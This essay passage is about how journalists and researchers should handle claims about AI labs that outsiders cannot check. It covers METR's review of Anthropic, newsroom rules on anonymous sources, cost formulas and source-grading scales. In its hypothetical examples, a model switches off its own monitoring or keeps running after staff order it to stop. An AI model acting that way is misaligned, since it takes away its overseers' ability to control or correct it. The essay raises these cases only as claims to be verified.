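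The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than double. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it did not tell readers how close the estimate was to double or how unsure the company was. An outsider could not have discovered this without access to both versions.

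METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's criticism may have influenced that decision, but here too the only public evidence is the order of events.

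Even the evidence METR saw in full often had several plausible interpretations. The published figures cover benchmark scores, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR is uncertain how these relate to wider abilities. METR's assessment therefore makes it more credible that AI development at Anthropic has sped up, but it can't confirm Coxon's forecast of what will follow.

METR is largely but not fully independent of AI companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

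In May 2026, METR also publicly criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, badly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably not have published that.

The larger weakness is that the company decides what the evaluators may examine. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation does not show that the answer was embarrassing. But insiders often claim that a lab neglects safety in favor of speed, and this check could have tested part of that claim. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

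## What should journalists and researchers do with claims they cannot check?

Embedded evaluators can see some of a lab's secret evidence, but few people who hear an insider's claim can. A reporter may get a call from an employee who wants to stay anonymous, or a researcher may find an alarming claim in a news story and have to decide whether to cite it. Newsrooms have written rules for using anonymous sources, and researchers can borrow from them.

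### Rules on anonymous sources

The news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) each set rules for their staff, Reuters in its *Standards & Values*. The New York Times tightened its rules in a 2016 memo that Poynter (2016) described. Its standards editor, Philip Corbett, explained the rules again in 2018, according to GetReligion's *Despite risks in a time of audience skepticism*. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, publishes a voluntary code. The table uses the code's 2014 wording, from SPJ's *Code* (2024).

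| Rules | When a reporter may use an unnamed source | Who must know or approve | How to treat the source's motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | The information matters to markets or the public, and nobody will give it on the record | A supervisor with a good editorial reason can ask for the name; a story with only one anonymous source needs special authorization | Weigh it along with the source's position and track record |
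| AP | The material is vital information, not opinion or speculation; there is no other way to get it; the source is reliable and in a position to know | A manager must approve | Describe it when relevant |
| New York Times | The information is newsworthy and credible, and the paper cannot report it any other way | An editor must know the name and a senior editor must approve; a source central to the story needs a further approval | Give readers a clear idea of it |
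| SPJ code | The source may face harm and has information that nobody else can provide | No rule | Consider it before promising anonymity, and explain why the source is anonymous |

An older Times memo, published in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources*, has the most practical advice. It told reporters to explain how a source knows something, with questions such as "Was he at the meeting?" and "Have they seen the document?" It also told them to disclose any grudge, for example if the company had fired the source. The 2016 guidelines also told reporters to prefer sources with "first-hand, direct knowledge", according to iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'*.

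Two of AP's rules would exclude a lot of AI news. AP bans quoting social media posts by people whose real identity is unknown, which would presumably rule out many leak accounts. It also bans speculation from anonymous sources, so it would probably have left out the unnamed researcher's prediction, reported by Axios in November 2026, that smarter models would be able to trick people. Even under AP's rules, Axios could have reported that employees were worried, since that is a fact about the employees.

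Readers can't check whether a newsroom follows its own rules. In a 2004 column, Daniel Okrent, then the New York Times's public editor, complained that the paper was still asking readers to "take things on faith" (revisited in Artspeak's *Daniel Okrent’s 2004 New York Times Column Even More Relevant Today*). Toronto Metropolitan University's *Anonymity and believability* cites a 2005 American survey in which 44% said that anonymity made them less likely to believe what they read.

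### When every source works in one building

Reuters tells its journalists to talk to people on all sides of a dispute. A reporter covering a merger can call both companies, their banks and a regulator, but one covering a secret AI model may be able to ask only the lab's own employees.

This makes AP's demand for more than one independent source hard to meet. Two employees who attended the same briefing are hardly better evidence than one, and an editor who knows both names may not know that they both attended it. The editor also needs to ask which test each person saw, and when. Even a story with two sources can contain details that come from only one, as the Reuters story about Q* did.

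Details that would convince readers can also expose the source. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees. "An employee" could be any of them, "a safety researcher" might leave 100 people, and "a safety researcher who watched the September test" might leave six, few enough for managers to question in an afternoon. Reporters therefore have good reason to keep the description vague, but a vague description can also hide how little the source knows.

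Describing sources' motives doesn't help much when they all have the same ones. Interviewing more employees will not cancel a bias they share because they all own shares in the company or joined it with the same fears. A reporter can at least find out whether a source still holds equity, is in a dispute with the company, or is about to join a rival.

Asking the company for comment carries risks too. The Media Integrity Project's *False Equivalence* (2026) reports that SPJ's revised code, approved by members in October 2026, requires journalists to give people a fair chance to answer allegations, without exception. But a detailed question about an internal test can reveal the source, and a vague one makes it easy for the company to send a vague denial. Reporters can reduce the risk by asking about the event itself and leaving out details that only their source would know.

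### Publish now or wait?

A reporter who has followed all these rules may still have a claim that nobody outside the lab can check. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media scholar Whitney Phillips warned that news coverage can spread a harmful message even when the reporter condemns it. Phillips advised reporters to ask whether a story had already spread beyond the community where it started. If it hadn't, coverage would mainly help it spread. In *Stop the Presses?* (2019), Joan Donovan and danah boyd argued for "strategic silence", in which editors deliberately withhold attention. Many newsrooms already withhold details of suicides to avoid encouraging imitation.

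This advice applies well to a theory circulating only among AI fans on X. A news story would take the theory to millions of people, and some would find it more plausible each time they saw it. The advice applies less well to Coxon's resignation post, which had 100 million views within days regardless of newspaper coverage.

Phillips was writing mainly about extremists and trolls, who wanted publicity and gained from it. When an insider accuses a powerful company, the company may be the one that gains from silence. OpenAI's exit agreements show the danger of waiting for a story to spread on its own, because they forbade signers from mentioning them. But Vox had the contract, so the case is a good argument for publishing documents early and a weaker one for publishing bare rumors.

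Tom Rosenstiel, a journalism scholar who advised SPJ on its new code, says in CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) that the press is now "less of a gatekeeper and more of an annotator". If he is right, a newspaper that ignores a popular rumor leaves it to accounts that sensationalize it. But an annotator needs something to add, such as where the claim came from or which part of it is known to be false.

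SPJ's new code tells journalists to challenge provable falsehoods and "avoid false equivalence". SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) reports that 93% of voting members supported it. The Media Integrity Project quotes Dan Axelrod, who led the revision, as saying reporters should "figure out which side is telling the truth". That is good advice when the records are available, but a reporter can't settle a dispute between an employee and a lab over a secret test without seeing the test logs. The reporter can still tell readers which record would settle it, who has it, and whether they refused to release it.

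Editors can make the choice clearer by comparing expected costs. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, D the harm that waiting would do if it is true, and F the harm that publishing would do if it is false. Publishing now has the lower expected cost when:

p × D > (1 − p) × F

This is the same as p > F / (D + F). For example, suppose an editor thinks that waiting a week to report a true claim would do 10 units of harm and publishing a false one would do 5. The editor should publish if the claim is more than 33% likely to be true, which is 5 / (10 + 5). The table applies this to the earlier example of a model that switched off its own monitoring.

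| Evidence | Chance the claim is true | Expected harm of waiting | Expected harm of publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 24% | 2.4 | 3.8 | Wait |
| Three employees who heard it at one meeting | 24% | 2.4 | 3.8 | Wait |
| Two independent employees | 65% | 6.5 | 1.7 | Publish |

Nobody can measure D and F precisely, but a rough comparison can be enough to decide. When the only evidence is one employee's word, publishing is better only if delay would do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a false report (0.76 / 0.24). An editor who thinks the two harms are similar can therefore wait.

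Careful wording changes the result by reducing F, the harm of a false report. If F falls from 5 to 3, the expected harm of publishing one employee's claim drops to 2.3, slightly below that of waiting. But other outlets may drop the careful wording, as some did with the Axios report of November 2026, and F then rises again. Editors should estimate F from the version most people will see.

A reporter can also reduce the danger without publishing, by urging the source to contact a regulator or by asking the company about it. These steps will be too slow to prevent some harms, and some companies will do nothing.

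When deciding whether to publish an unverified claim about extinction, an editor should count only the harm that publishing now, instead of later, would prevent. If the editor counts the value of every human life, almost any rumor will seem worth publishing. Running a vague rumor a week early would probably do very little to prevent a catastrophe, while reporting a specific security flaw before a model's release might do much more.

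### Two tools for grading claims

Intelligence agencies often have to act on reports from people they cannot name. NATO forces use the Admiralty code, which gives every report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Letter | The source is | Number | The information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
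| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

Grading the source and the information separately helps because good sources sometimes pass on bad information. If an employee with a perfect record repeats an unlikely story from the cafeteria, the story might get an A5. If a stranger sends a reporter a contract and two former employees independently confirm it, the contract could get an F1.

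The letter grade works poorly for whistleblowers because it depends largely on a source's record, and most whistleblowers have never spoken to a reporter before. They should therefore get an F, but an editor who reads F as "bad" would have turned away Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who were right about Theranos. Records are also specific to a subject. A leak account that often gets release dates right has not shown that it can judge whether a model is dangerous.

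People also have trouble keeping the two grades separate. In a 1968 study of US Army reports, James Baker and colleagues found that raters mostly gave matching grades, such as B2, so the second grade added little. *Meta-Informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (David Mandel and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts, who judged how likely a report was to be accurate given its grades. When the letter and number did not match, analysts agreed less with one another and were less consistent when they judged the same grades again. The code is therefore least dependable for grades like A5 and F1, where separate grades should help most.

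The US intelligence standard ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and the standard assigns a range to each term:

- "almost no chance": 1–5%
- "very unlikely": 5–20%
- "unlikely": 20–45%
- "roughly even chance": 45–55%
- "likely": 55–80%
- "very likely": 80–95%
- "almost certain": 95–99%

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is. For example, a person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. They might also give a stranger's story a 50% chance of being true, but with low confidence, because one document could move the estimate to 5% or 95%. Under ICD 203, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

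Ordinary readers interpret these terms more consistently when they also see the numbers. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 terms. Readers' interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time when they saw only the words and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Letting readers open a table of definitions made little difference. A journalist who writes "unlikely" should therefore put the range next to it, though some readers will still misinterpret the term.

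### A procedure, applied to a forum rumor

Journalists and researchers can combine these rules and tools into a procedure. In an invented example, an anonymous commenter on an AI forum writes, "A friend at a big lab says someone very senior there admits they've lost control of a model." The commenter names no lab and no person. Several users reply with guesses about who the senior person is, and one user says they have "heard the same thing".

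1. Split the claim into parts. The commenter is making at least three claims, which are that the friend works at a lab, that a senior person made the remark, and that the lab lost control of a model. Each needs different evidence. "Lost control" could mean anything from a model ignoring an instruction in a test to a model copying itself onto outside computers.

2. Find the origin. The commenter did not hear the remark, and the friend may not have heard it directly either. Each retelling can lose a qualifier such as "in a test" or "for a few minutes". If each of two retellings has an 80% chance of keeping the meaning, there is only a 64% chance that both did. In April 2003 the New York Times reported that, according to an Iraqi scientist, Iraq had kept illicit weapons until the eve of the war. The reporter, Judith Miller, had the story largely at third hand, and searchers never found the stockpiles.

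3. Count the independent sources. The thread has at most one so far. The user who "heard the same thing" could be a second, but may have heard it from the same friend or from an earlier post. A reporter can ask that user when they heard it, who told them, and what exactly the person said. If both versions include the same odd phrase, they probably have the same origin.

4. Ask for documents, or for details that outsiders can check. The friend may be unable to share test results without breaking the law or a contract, but might be able to give the date of the incident or the name of an outside service that it affected. Reporters should avoid publishing a leaked document word for word without checking with the source, because companies can give each employee a slightly different copy to find out who leaked it.

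5. Say what would refute the claim. The commenter's version is so vague that almost nothing could. A better version would be "in October a model at this lab kept running for an hour after staff ordered it to stop". Complete logs showing that the model stopped at once would refute it, unless somebody had altered them.

6. Publish the uncertainty in the headline, if there is enough to publish. SPJ's 2014 code told journalists to take special care not to oversimplify when promoting a story. "AI boss admits losing control" would be misleading here, since nobody has shown that any boss said it. If the rumor had already spread widely, "Forum post claims lab lost control of AI; no evidence released" would be accurate.

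7. Set a date to return to it. A reporter might check again when the lab publishes its next risk report, or when California releases its first summaries of safety incidents in 2027. If nothing has appeared by then, that counts a little against the claim, but only as much as the lab could have been expected to disclose.

The forum rumor gets an F6 on the Admiralty scale because outsiders can judge neither the commenter nor the claim. A reporter could put the likelihood of a serious loss of control at "very unlikely (5–20%)" and add, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low. The rumor is worth a few phone calls, but not a story unless the reporter reaches the friend or finds a checkable detail.

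Nobody should try to guess who the senior person is. If twelve people fit the description, a random guess has at least an 11 in 12 chance of being wrong, and higher if the remark was never made. Guessing could harm someone who had nothing to do with the rumor, or expose the friend if the guess is right. Readers who add a name can also make the rumor look better supported, because a name is more memorable than "someone very senior".

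The headline on Axios's November 2026 report left out the insiders who thought the problem was fixable. Following the same procedure, Axios could have written "Many AI lab employees doubt new models are safe to release; others see a fix". This is less exciting, but readers who saw only the headline would know that the insiders disagreed.

### Corrections and Community Notes

Reuters tells its staff to correct errors "promptly, clearly and comprehensively". Readers seem to want corrections to be more prominent. Respondents to a 2026 SPJ survey asked for this and for more openness about anonymous sources, and 68% said they had seen unethical journalism in the past year, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America’s Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (2026).

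Ordinary corrections work poorly for uncheckable claims because nobody knows yet whether the claims are wrong. Fact Crescendo's article on the Orion rumor was reasonable when OpenAI had just denied the story, but it needed an update four months later, when Altman confirmed the model's name. Updating the original page doesn't change the copies on other sites, so the outlet should also contact the sites it knows copied the story.

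A correction should say which part of a claim was wrong. IBTimes UK could have reported that a former OpenAI executive apparently did talk about "summoning aliens" and meant it as a metaphor. Readers would then have learned that the literal story was false without concluding that someone had invented the quotation.

On X, users can correct posts through Community Notes. A note appears publicly only if users who have disagreed about other notes agree that it is helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, a 2025 study, covered about 40,000 posts. After a note appeared, a post got on average 46% fewer reposts, 44% fewer likes and 14% fewer views than the researchers estimated it would have had without one.

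The effect over a post's whole life was much smaller, with 12% fewer reposts and 13% fewer likes, mostly because notes appear late. If notes cut later reposts by 46% but all reposts by only 12%, roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, 2024) found no significant drop in overall engagement with misleading tweets after Twitter introduced the feature. They thought notes arrived too late to affect the most viral stage. Both results can be true, because notes can reduce the spread of the posts that get them while doing little about misleading posts in general.

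Most notes never appear. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since that September were still unrated. Eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. One of them drafted a note saying a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, when it was from October 2025. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the false claim, then deleted it.

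Community Notes are also poorly suited to claims about secret models. A note can point out that a post misquotes an article or leaves out "some employees", because anyone can check that. But users outside the lab can't verify whether a model is out of control. If they vote according to what they already think of AI companies, people who usually disagree are unlikely to agree on a note.

### Citing anonymous claims in research

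A researcher can safely cite an anonymous claim as evidence that somebody made it. "Mills reported that many employees doubt the models can be safely released" is accurate, while "the models cannot be safely released (Mills, 2026)" presents a reported belief as a finding. The researcher should also keep the important qualifiers, explain how the source knew, and include the company's reply.

Researchers should cite the first report and save a dated copy, because the wording can change within hours, as it did in the Reuters story about Q*. If five papers cite the same article for a claim, a literature review should count them as one source, because repeated citations can create a false impression of agreement, just as reposts can.

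A researcher who interviews insiders can adapt the newsroom rule by sharing each interviewee's name with a second team member, if the interviewee agrees. Deleting the anonymous claims from a draft also helps show whether the conclusion depends on them. If it does, the conclusion should be as tentative as those claims.

Claims from the companies need the same care. In October 2025, for example, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, according to Everything PR News' *How OpenAI Fixed Its AI-Hype Problem*, and the post was taken down. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper solving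 the problem. A careful literature search before the announcement could have caught the mistake.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. This time the company had first sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians. Nine of them, including the Fields Medal winner Tim Gowers, checked it step by step and explained it in a 19-page companion paper. One of the nine had called the 2025 announcement a dramatic misrepresentation.

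The most important difference between OpenAI's two claims is that the second was true. Everything PR News, a public relations site, leaves this out and attributes the second claim's better reception to the way OpenAI made it. The early check still mattered, because the mathematicians could have found an error before the company said anything in public.

Labs can't copy this method exactly for claims about danger or safety. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but a written description of a model does not show how the model behaves, so outside testers would need access to the model and its records. Before citing such a claim, a researcher can still ask who outside the company checked it, what they were allowed to see, and whether they could have published a negative result.
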